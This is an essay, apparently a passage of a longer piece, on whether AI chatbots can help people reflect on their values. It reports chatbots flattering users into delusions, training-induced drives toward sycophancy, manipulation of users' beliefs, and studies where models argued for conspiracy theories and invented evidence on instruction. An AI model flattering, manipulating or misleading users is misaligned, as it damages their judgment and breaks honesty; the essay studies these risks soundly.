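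Dai answered the point about time with a formula. Suppose the chance of solving a problem within x years is 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). The chance is 50% at the start, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty, so the second decade adds less than the first. But if a good future depends on solving four such independent problems, the chance of solving them all is about 6% at the start, 32% after ten years and 59% after twenty, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that MacAskill's conclusion depends on how many separate problems have to be solved.

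Dai and MacAskill's disagreement about using AI for the work matters more for value idealization. Dai objected that human judgment is the only way people can measure progress in philosophy, and that it may be easier for AI to exploit this judgment than to make real progress. He also pointed out that AI might give different people very different answers. MacAskill shares part of this concern, since his list of things to prevent includes extremely partisan AI advisers, which would reinforce people's existing worldviews.

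Another Forethought interview covered whether people could tell that an AI was better at philosophy than they are, and whether developers might select against moral conclusions that seemed weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. AI would then learn to stay close to what its trainers already believed, which would close reflection without the extravagant praise seen in Brooks's case. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but still thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy.

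### What two accounts infer from the cases

Dai made his original argument years before the 2025 cases, which add evidence that chatbots can damage people's judgment without anyone intending it. One therapist who has written about the cases infers that if chatbots whose makers want them to be helpful and honest can do this as a side effect, a system designed to do it should be far more effective. For this therapist, the main harm is that people lose the ability to correct their beliefs, whatever those beliefs are, which is nearly the same as closure of reflection.

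The therapist does not conclude that heavy chatbot use is a sign of illness or that it will mislead everyone. It is also unclear from the cases whether chatbots make more people susceptible to delusions or only reach susceptible people whom earlier technologies missed. The therapist believes that some of the insights people gain from chatbots are real, and suspects that a chatbot's patience and responsiveness may produce both the insights and the delusions. If so, making a chatbot less responsive would also make it less useful for reflection.

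Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a different lesson in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that chatbots readily agree that pushing people towards psychosis is wrong and can explain how to avoid it, yet do it anyway. They compare this to a man, John, who says that flattering a friend on the edge of psychosis is harmful, and then flatters such friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, even if his friends were already vulnerable and he is kind to everyone else. They also stress that chatbots kept behaving this way for months while developers were trying to stop it. On 28 April 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid sycophantic flattery, but most of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares cite came later.

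They think chatbots reinforce delusions because training gives AI drives its developers didn't intend. They don't think chatbots plan to make people psychotic, since a chatbot that had a hedge fund manager under its influence didn't get him to pay vulnerable people to chat more. They also say their point is not that small harms now foreshadow larger ones. They even think there is a decent chance that companies will get this particular problem under control, though they expect its cause to remain.

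*If Anyone Builds It* doesn't apply this to value idealization, but the gap between a chatbot's stated principles and its behaviour matters there too. An AI might describe good reflection perfectly and still guide people through it badly, so asking it about reflection would be a poor test of how well it guides them. I'm less sure that the chatbots "know better" in the relevant sense. Gemini rejected a summary of Brooks's theory but accepted the theory when it joined the conversation partway through. Perhaps it had drives that its knowledge didn't control, or perhaps it failed to recognize in a long conversation what it could recognize in a summary. Greater capability might fix a failure of recognition, but it wouldn't by itself correct a wrong drive.

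### When everyone consults the same AI

Coherent extrapolated volition would act on the wishes that people share after reflection, so it matters whether AI can also produce false agreement across a whole population. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that it can. Language models learn from what people write and prefer, repeat it to their users, and then learn from the users they have influenced. Qiu and colleagues think this loop could lead to lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and persistent while alternatives fade.

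In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone takes a new, imperfect measurement and hears the estimate of an AI adviser that pools everyone's estimates. People treat the adviser as an independent source, although its estimate already includes their own, so they count their own evidence twice. The adviser then learns from their exaggerated confidence, and the cycle repeats.

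Let N be the number of participants including the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's, where 1 is the weight they give their own. The outcome depends on the product

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is at most 1, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the estimates settle with certainty on a wrong number. New measurements add to people's confidence at a steady rate, but the recycled opinions compound, so the errors in the earliest measurements soon outweigh all the evidence that arrives later.

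With 100 people and one AI, any two weights above 0.1 are enough to meet the condition. That is a low bar, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and abilities AI doesn't learn from people also counteract the effect. The theorem doesn't establish how far the final number will be from the truth, so the error could be very small. For a single user, a case other researchers have modelled in more detail, the condition requires at least one side to trust the other's opinion more than its own.

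The researchers also simulated 100 people debating four claims from a Reddit forum, such as that population decline is a great thing for future generations. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played each person, as well as an authority who summarized everyone's opinions and reported the summary back to them. Another model rated each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the run about Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions began in two camps with an average near the middle and ended around 0.9.

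Simple averaging would have left them near the middle, so the language model itself probably contributed to the shift. But the researchers had instructed the artificial people to consult the authority and specified how much to trust it, and no new evidence arrived from outside. The simulation therefore shows how the loop might work, but not how strongly real people would respond to it.

For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations, arranged them in a tree, and focused on the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is based on picking two concepts at random and finding the size of the smallest branch that contains both. It is 1 if the concepts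 are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical.

The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The results were clearer for new versions of the models. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data. An analysis that followed the most active 1% of users individually gave negative estimates on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

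Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, since something else might have changed on the same dates. The measure also records which concepts people write about, so two users arguing opposite sides of a question could look alike. Lower diversity may mean that people hold more similar values, or only that they bring a narrower range of subjects to the chatbot.

The loop could still cause a scheme for finding shared values to produce the wrong ones. Brooks's chatbot led him away from what everyone around him believed, so his friends and family had a chance to notice. If a common AI adviser led everyone to the same mistaken values, nobody would stand out, and their agreement would look like the coherence that Yudkowsky's scheme is meant to find.

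Opponents of this view dispute different parts of the argument from endorsement. Some think AI can open reflection, and they deny that training on approval has to produce an assistant that withholds objections. Others think idealization rules such cases out. They deny that idealization relies on the same kind of approval, because they count the verdict of a better-informed person, including one who has heard what the chatbot left out. Bentham's Bulldog disputes the pessimistic conclusion itself, because he thinks AI could reason well about philosophical questions even where people can't verify its answers.

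## The view that AI can open reflection

The argument from endorsement depends on the assumption that an assistant trained on approval will keep uncomfortable considerations from its user, but on the optimistic view, people can build assistants that raise them. Brooks struggled to find anyone who would examine his theory, whereas a chatbot replies at once, can draw on some knowledge of almost any subject, and can address the particular reasons a person gives. If developers directed these abilities towards raising objections, a chatbot could help people who have no friend or expert with time to argue with them.

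### Assistants that model their users

Critch and Krueger (2020) discuss AI-assisted deliberation as a research direction in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They have a narrower use in mind than value idealization. They think people may eventually need AI to help them judge whether other AI systems are safe. The assistant may need a model of what the person believes to know when and how to help, and knowing where human thinking tends to go wrong also helps.

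One of their examples involves two people and no AI. Alice runs a law firm. In a busy week she gets a long email from a company and misses the last line, which asks whether her firm might take the company on as a client. She replies, "Thanks for the update." Her assistant, Bob, guesses that she overlooked the ending and asks her to reread the email. She does, and offers the company a meeting. Bob knew what Alice cared about, noticed what she had missed, and directed her back to the evidence, without changing what she wants or telling her what to think.

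The same knowledge would help someone who wanted to deceive her. Critch and Krueger warn that a detailed model of a person could reveal what that person would need to see or hear to adopt a particular belief. They also worry that a system could win people's trust by satisfying their short-term preferences, then exploit that trust in ways those people would regret. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chatbots already agree inappropriately more often when they have a profile of the user, so a better model of the user won't by itself produce a better Bob.

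### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried out a form of AI-assisted reflection in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted a description of human values that developers could train an AI on. They object that coherent extrapolated volition treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI has to infer from outside. They instead ask people directly and keep a record that others can inspect.

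They define a value, roughly, as something a person considers when choosing, and not merely because it is a means to an end. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for a place that is open and intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects what she cares about in the friendship.

Participants first chose one of three difficult questions that a user might put to a chatbot, such as how to advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what an AI should consider in its answer. If someone offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. It summarized the answers on a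 "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit.

Next, GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards where one value might improve on the other, and wrote a story about an imaginary person who moved from the first to the second. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call value B wiser than value A in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by B no longer needs A there, because B clarifies what mattered about A or balances it with other important values.

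Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from A to B. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages by their links, which lets support accumulate along the arrows. If people think A is wiser than B, and D is wiser than A, then support for A also counts toward D. A simple count of votes for each value would lose this information.

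The researchers recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes, and 97% arrived at a values card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, where the arrows led back to their starting point. About 89% of participants felt well represented. After seeing which neighbouring values others had judged wiser or less wise, about as many thought their own value had a fair position. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values.

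One result suggests that the process can pick up relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, participants mentioned that they had had an abortion or considered one. Their most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of these interviews. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This is only one value on one question, though, and people with experience of a decision can still be wrong about it.

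The graph also shows that participants agreed it was wiser for a chatbot to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of diverse viewpoints.

The weak point is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have approved of a well-told story rather than the change itself. One test would be to write an equally good story about the reverse change and see whether people approve of that too. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a convincing story can sway participants. The near absence of cycles is reassuring only if it reflects participants' judgment, but it might partly reflect GPT-4's consistency in choosing which changes to propose.

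Most of the other evidence is participants' endorsement, and someone who accepts the argument from endorsement would expect people to feel well represented even by a process that had led them astray. But unlike in Brooks's case, strangers with no stake in the participants' conclusions judged whether a change was an improvement. This check was not fully independent, because they all read stories by GPT-4. If the model had a moral blind spot, it could have misled them all in the same direction.

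### What can wait and what can't

Dai wants a long pause in AI development partly because it may take decades to understand what good philosophical reasoning is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, doesn't think people have to wait until they understand it. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he argues that a good future probably depends on getting many philosophical questions right, but that nobody has to answer them now, or even know what procedure would answer them. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, and that this has always been their situation.

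The philosophy Carlsmith has in mind extends familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. One example is the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People's existing moral practices may not determine a single correct answer, but people may still care a great deal about how an AI reaches one. Carlsmith therefore wants AI to do philosophy in a "human-like" way, meaning the way the people concerned would endorse. He recognizes that different people might endorse different ways, just as they hold different values.

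He expects sufficiently advanced AI to be capable of this. Making sure that an AI actually reasons this way is harder. This gap between what an AI can do and what it does resembles the one that Yudkowsky and Soares see between chatbots' stated principles and their behaviour.

Carlsmith worries most about philosophical mistakes that lead humanity permanently down the wrong path. He is less worried about most others, because people make them all the time and carry on, and an AI that is unsure can often just ask. He also doubts that an AI's concepts have to match human ones exactly. An AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty could still be honest in the cases that matter.

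On this view, developers would first build AI systems that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and help with tasks that don't demand a subtle grasp of human values. People would then use these systems to prepare for more delicate questions, such as how to govern the colonization of space. They might build AI that reasons more like people do, find ways to enhance human thinking, or develop whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a human mind on a computer.

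Manipulation doesn't fit this schedule, because the researchers developing the better tools would already be working with AI systems capable of manipulating them. Those systems would have to be safe in this respect from the start. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, but manipulation is harder to recognize. In the example of the ageing father, the chatbot told no lies, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it manipulated the daughter.

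Carlsmith thinks that even fairly minimal safety may depend on a very capable AI extending the human concept of manipulation to new cases, including ones people can't understand, in ways they would endorse. Asking people what counts as manipulation is a weaker safeguard than asking them about other concepts, because the AI may already have influenced their answer. His argument therefore supports AI-assisted reflection only conditionally. People can leave most questions about values for later, as long as the AI they use in the meantime doesn't manipulate them.

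### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence that a chatbot can weaken a fixed belief comes from research on conspiracy theories, which psychologists often treat as a prime example of beliefs that resist evidence. One influential explanation is that people hold on to these theories because they meet a psychological need, such as the need for certainty or control, so facts should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the facts presented to believers had not been good enough. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and a general rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced them.

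In two experiments, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a single statement, which the participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then had a three-round conversation with the same model, lasting about eight minutes. The model was given their reasons and instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. The other participants talked to it about something unrelated. All of them knew they were talking to an AI.

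In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. This was a drop of about 20% from believers' initial level. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell, by about 3 points.

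These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The 20% effect still held and still lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

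Even so, most believers kept their beliefs. In the first experiment, only 27.4% of the treatment group fell below the midpoint of the scale. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was about 6 points, with a margin of error from almost zero to 11. These people were probably the most like Brooks or Torres, whose beliefs had taken over their lives. An eight-minute survey task also differs greatly from a weeks-long conversation in which the chatbot has offered an explanation for every doubt.

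Later studies looked at why the conversations work. *Just the facts* tested eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect held up in most of them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 955 people in which the effect didn't depend on people knowing they were talking to a machine. A separate team in the Netherlands and Germany reduced health-related conspiracy beliefs, "not because of but despite" people's perception of the chatbot as AI, according to the full title of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026). The conversations seem to work mainly because they provide relevant evidence, which a patient human expert could in principle provide too.

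Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tried the method on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. One version of the chatbot tailored its arguments to the participants' information and another to their values. Both worked about equally well, and the firmest believers changed their minds the most. Evidently people can be very confident in a belief and still respond to objections, so confidence alone is a poor sign that someone is no longer open to reflection.

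### Talking people into them

The chatbots in these experiments argued against falsehoods because researchers had told them to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when chatbots are told to argue for falsehoods instead. Across four studies, they asked each of 3,996 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it.

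In the first study, the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards. The model raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. In the second study, the ordinary version of GPT-4o had almost exactly the same effects. In both studies, people found the chatbot that promoted the theory more collaborative and thought it gave stronger arguments and more new information, so someone looking for a good partner in reflection might well have chosen the one that was misleading them.

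One participant was unsure whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and put the chance at 49%. After a conversation with the chatbot, the participant put it at 99%. The chatbot then corrected its false claims in a second conversation, and the participant's confidence dropped to 10%. Such corrections generally worked well. In the first study they lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

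This is good news for correcting false beliefs, but it makes the earlier results harder to interpret. Someone who goes from 49 to 99 to 10 in one sitting may have weighed the evidence each time, or may have believed whatever the chatbot said last. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, which fits the second explanation. So when a chatbot weakens someone's belief, the person may not have examined it. There was some sign, however, that the truth was more persuasive. In the first study, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

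In the third study, the researchers made a larger difference by telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued in favour. It didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often ended up arguing against it while presenting accurate facts.

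The instruction didn't remove the problem, because true statements can still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, a chatbot that promoted a theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

The fourth study compared four of the most advanced models at the time and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised users' belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. So developers can build a chatbot that resists an instruction to mislead, though three of these four models did not resist it. The study doesn't show whether developers can also train out the habit of agreeing with users, since none of these users had asked the chatbot to share their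 view.

### Questions without an answer key

The main objection to citing this research in support of AI-assisted reflection is that the researchers knew the answers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that 91% of the participants' theories were false and only 2% were true, so they could tell the chatbot which way to argue and count a fall in belief as an improvement. Nobody has a comparable way to check how much a woman owes her ageing father. If a chatbot raised her sense of duty by 12 points, we couldn't tell from that number whether it had helped her.

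Carlsmith's essay strengthens the objection. Forecasts about AI are hard to check now, but people can score older or shorter-term forecasts to learn which methods work. People never get this kind of feedback in ethics. Even if they come to agree on a moral question, that doesn't show they are right.

Political questions can fall in between. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists, so the standard for a right answer was expert opinion. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. People would probably suspect an AI guide to moral questions of bias more often, and with more justification.

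One reply is that a chatbot can be useful before anyone knows the answer. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All 1,514 participants suspected a conspiracy. Talking with a chatbot lowered belief in their theories by about 7 points compared with a conversation about something else, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts.

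Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump or his motives, and the chatbot relied less on facts and reasoning than it had with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, pointed people to credible sources, and asked open questions, such as what evidence would support or challenge their suspicions. People's trust in the official explanation didn't rise significantly, perhaps because there wasn't yet a clear one. This is roughly what should happen if the conversation reduces unwarranted certainty without making people certain of something else.

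The later effects were mixed. After the second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, participants who had talked to the chatbot about the first were less likely to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on suspicions about a mass shooting at a Michigan church a few weeks later. They did lower general belief in conspiracies by about 3 points when measured a month later. If the chatbot taught people to think more cautiously, the lesson carried over only some of the time.

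Another reply is that many values depend on factual beliefs, which can be checked. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, 1,224 American adults who believed such a theory either talked to a chatbot that tried to debunk it or were in one of two control groups. The debunking conversations reduced belief in the theory, and participants who initially had an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. Similarly, a chatbot that corrected the beliefs of the man in the custody battle might change what he wants without telling him what to want.

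This covers only part of the problem, because two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what a child owes a parent. For these disagreements, the most promising approach may be to give the chatbot a method instead of a conclusion. The instruction to argue truthfully, for example, favoured the truth without specifying which theories were false. But it worked because GPT-4o was already fairly accurate about the facts. An instruction to argue wisely would likewise depend on the model's standard of wisdom, which no fact-checker could assess.

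The moral graph interviews come closer to reflection that doesn't assume a correct answer. The chatbot didn't argue for a particular conclusion, and its questions led people from slogans to the concerns behind them. But Klingefjord and colleagues didn't measure whether participants became more responsive to objections. A better test would present people with a strong objection to their values before and after the interview, and check whether they could state it fairly and answer it. Someone could pass that test without changing their mind, so the researchers wouldn't need to know which values were correct.

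## The view that idealization rules such cases out

Someone can accept the worst accounts of the 2025 cases and still think AI should serve idealized values. Brooks spent three weeks acting on a false belief. Schemes such as coherent extrapolated volition are based on what a person would want if they knew more, and a Brooks who knew more would have known that his theory was worthless. On this view, the failure of his reflection is no objection to the ideal, just as a mistake in someone's sums is no objection to arithmetic. The ideal also explains what went wrong, since the chatbot led him away from what he would have wanted had he known the facts.

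### Full information

Philosophers call theories of this kind full-information accounts of value. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, developed one of the best known. He takes a person, A, and imagines A+, the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no faults in working out how to reach his ends. Something is good for A if A+ would want himself to want it were he in A's position. (Railton treats what is morally right as a separate question.)

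Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead, even though he also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy them. Railton asks what A+ wants for A because what A+ wants for himself would be a poor guide. For instance, A+ has no use for more information, though A may badly need it.

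A fully informed Brooks would have known that ChatGPT's programs had not broken any encryption, and would probably have wanted the actual Brooks to stop writing to security agencies and get some sleep. Brooks's actions after he learned that the theory was false fit this account.

The philosopher David Enoch asked why better-informed desires should have more authority than the ones a person actually has. He used the example of a watch. A new battery makes a watch a better guide to the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no such reason to change the battery. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct them first.

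Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that there are independent facts to get right, but that they are facts about the options. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Information matters because it makes her desire respond to the marriage as it would really be. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel's reply fits Brooks well, because Brooks wanted to warn the world about a discovery he had not made.

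Another version excludes flattery by definition. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett describes a test that the philosopher Richard Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly considers the relevant facts about something she desires, without the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards or punishments. If the desire survives, it is rational. ChatGPT kept flattering Brooks, so his three weeks with it would not count as such a test.

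Sennett objects that some desires pass too easily, because if information has no effect on a severely psychotic person, all of that person's desires count as rational. Brandt accepted a milder version of this result for desires learned so firmly in childhood that nothing can remove them.

Delusions raise the same difficulty because they resist argument. The defence of idealization therefore can't depend on merely telling a deluded person the facts. It needs something like A+, a version of the person who knows the facts and so can't believe the opposite. This rules out Brooks's belief only by stipulation, and it doesn't explain how a deluded person could become his A+.

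### Brooks without the mathematics

Most of what Brooks wanted depended on the false mathematics. He sent the warnings only because he thought encryption had failed, and if he hadn't believed the mathematics, he would have had much less reason to work through meals. But he also seems to have enjoyed ChatGPT's praise and wanted his ideas to matter. With full information, he would probably enjoy the praise less, because he would know how freely chatbots give it. He might well still want his ideas to matter, but there is nothing delusional about that.

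Suppose he had gone further and decided that those weeks, despite the error, had shown him he was meant for a life of ideas and should give up recruiting. He could still learn relevant facts, such as how talented he was, whether he could earn a living, and what his son would have to go without. But even after learning them, he would have to decide how much such a life was worth to him. Full information deals well with the real case because so much of that case depended on one false claim.

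### A break with the family

A second example, also invented, doesn't centre on such a claim. Hannah is 30 and has lunch with her parents and brother most Sundays. Her mother criticizes her clothes, her brother gets most of the attention, and she often drives home annoyed. In January she starts telling a chatbot about it. The chatbot asks when she last felt like herself at that table, and she can't remember. It asks what she would do with her Sundays if nobody would be hurt. When she mentions that her father once drove through the night to fetch her from a hospital, it calls this a kind memory and returns to what she needs now. By May she has stopped visiting and answering calls, and she says this is what she authentically wanted all along.

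The chatbot told her nothing false about her family. Hannah still remembers her father's drive, but it counts for less than it did.

A fully informed Hannah would know how her parents will take the break and what it will be like to miss her father's last years. She would also know that the chatbot would have supported the lunches just as warmly if she had leaned toward them. Knowing this might change her mind. Carlsmith, the philosopher who thinks people can leave most questions about values for later, has written about the limits of idealized values. In one of his examples, a woman feels passionately about a cause but would lose that passion if she realized she was trying to impress a friend.

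But Hannah might know all this and still be grateful for the chatbot's questions. Suppose she had instead spent those months talking to an aunt who is fond of the whole family, and had decided to keep going to lunch. With full information, she might be just as grateful to the aunt, so the two versions of Hannah could agree on every fact and still want different things.

Perhaps the way the chatbot influenced Hannah disqualifies the result. Carlsmith considers the idea that persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked regardless of its content. A chatbot that supports whichever way its user leans looks suspect by this standard. But Carlsmith points out that growing up in a family also looks suspect, because a child would have become attached to a different family in much the same way. Applied strictly, the standard would discredit Hannah's love for her parents as well as her wish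 to leave them.

Lonnie's case was easier because he already wanted to feel better, and the facts showed him how. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) looks at things people want for their own sake. His example is David, who is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival nearby. If David doesn't care about music now but would become a fan if fully informed, Zhuang doubts that the fan's wishes give the present David a reason to go to the festival. Hannah could likewise ask whether the wishes of a fully informed self who had come to love Sunday lunch give her present self a reason to act.

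The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed adviser could compare such different lives. Reviewing her work, Norlin (1995) explains that choosing between a life of sympathy and one of indifference to others changes a person's tastes, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Hannah has a milder version of this problem, since either years of closeness or years of distance would lead her to value what they offered. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible. He also suggests a more modest standard, under which the adviser knows only what the person herself is capable of knowing.

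Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, proposes a related limit: my fully informed self can reasonably want me to want something only if the information it could reliably convey to me could lead me to want it. This would restrict the adviser to recommending what Hannah could come to want, but both versions of her could probably explain their reasons to Hannah as she was in January.

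### Which process counts as ideal

Carlsmith once treated something like the full-information view as his best guess about what makes things valuable. He came to doubt that idealized values have the authority people want from them, because of problems with indeterminacy, circularity and passivity.

He starts with a robot whose programmers wrote its goal, making paperclips, into one place in its design, so they could give it any amount of knowledge and check that the goal was still there. Humans have no such place, only a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions that idealization is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. On this view, those values are whatever the right process produces, so nobody can choose the right process by checking that it preserves them.

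Indeterminacy arises because different processes may produce different values. The order in which someone reads books or meets people may matter, even if she eventually reads and meets them all. More information may not help, because if Hannah can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts she knows now, it is unclear why she could if she knew all the facts.

Judging which Hannah had the better process is circular. Someone who thinks she should have heard from her family is probably giving weight to loyalty, while someone who thinks she needed protection from their pressure is giving weight to independence. But Hannah was using the process to work out how to weigh the two. Her own views on how to reflect may also conflict, or may be bad, since some people would happily choose a process that kept them from learning anything uncomfortable.

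Defining the right process as the one Hannah would choose if she were idealized is circular. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. We could require that Hannah approve of the process once she has the values it produces. Both the chatbot's process and the aunt's pass this test, because Hannah is grateful either way. Brainwashing would pass too if it left its victim grateful. The test applies reflective stability to the process as well as the values, and a spurious fixed point can satisfy it.

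The third problem, passivity, comes from treating the idealized self as an authority to obey. A person might always try to do what she would do with full information. But if she had that information, she would be trying to predict her own decision instead of making it. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self.

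Hannah sounds slightly passive when she describes what she "authentically wanted all along", because she presents a decision as a discovery. But she could have made the same break while calling it a decision. Her case mainly illustrates indeterminacy, and the circularity that arises when someone tries to resolve it.

### Whether the choice of process is harmless

Defenders can let the idealized person choose the conditions of her own reflection. Dai has proposed simulating people who live with others in a safe, familiar environment where no outsider can manipulate them. Another researcher worried that people reasoning in such an environment would lack important experiences. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, said waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, then changed his mind after undergoing it. The reply was that idealized people could choose to have such experiences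 when they were ready.

An idealized Hannah could therefore exclude the chatbot, ask her brother to argue with her, or try a year of each life. This would rule out many processes like those of 2025, since few people would knowingly choose a guide that flattered them. But Hannah might choose different conditions in January than in May. She seems the better judge in January because the chatbot hadn't influenced her yet, although her family had already influenced her for 30 years.

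A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested moving in small steps, each supporting the next, and starting with whatever is most obviously wrong. For Brooks, an obvious first step would have been to eat a meal and get a night's sleep. The reader acknowledged that even simple steps involve value judgements. Hannah would reach controversial ones almost immediately.

Good processes may also converge. Railton suggested that if the order in which people learn things doesn't matter in the end, many small changes in belief might add up to a definite answer about what A+ would want. He called this a big "if". He also observed that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do, so the two Hannahs might eventually agree.

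If A+ found several options equally appealing, Railton would accept them all as equally good. That answer works if a single Hannah would be content with either life, but not if there are two Hannahs who each think the other has made a terrible mistake. Carlsmith grants that some vagueness is tolerable, since some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs that takes. And hardly any plausible version of a person would devote his life to eating bricks. Idealization can therefore rule out a great deal, including Brooks's warnings, without settling what Hannah should do.

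Defenders can add that some choice of process is unavoidable. If Hannah had never opened the chatbot, her Sundays would have kept shaping what she wanted, though nobody had chosen them as an ideal way to reflect. Refusing to idealize would only leave her with the influences she already had, so an ideal that requires choosing a process is no worse than ordinary life.

A bolder argument is that the choice is also harmless. Hannah loses nothing by trusting one good process, because either all good processes converge or, if they don't, no outcome is better than another. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this works only for people whose values are still unsettled. Someone with firm convictions could lose something she thinks worth fighting for. If Hannah firmly valued her father's company in January, a process that ended it would be a loss by the standards she held then, even if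 she didn't miss it afterwards.

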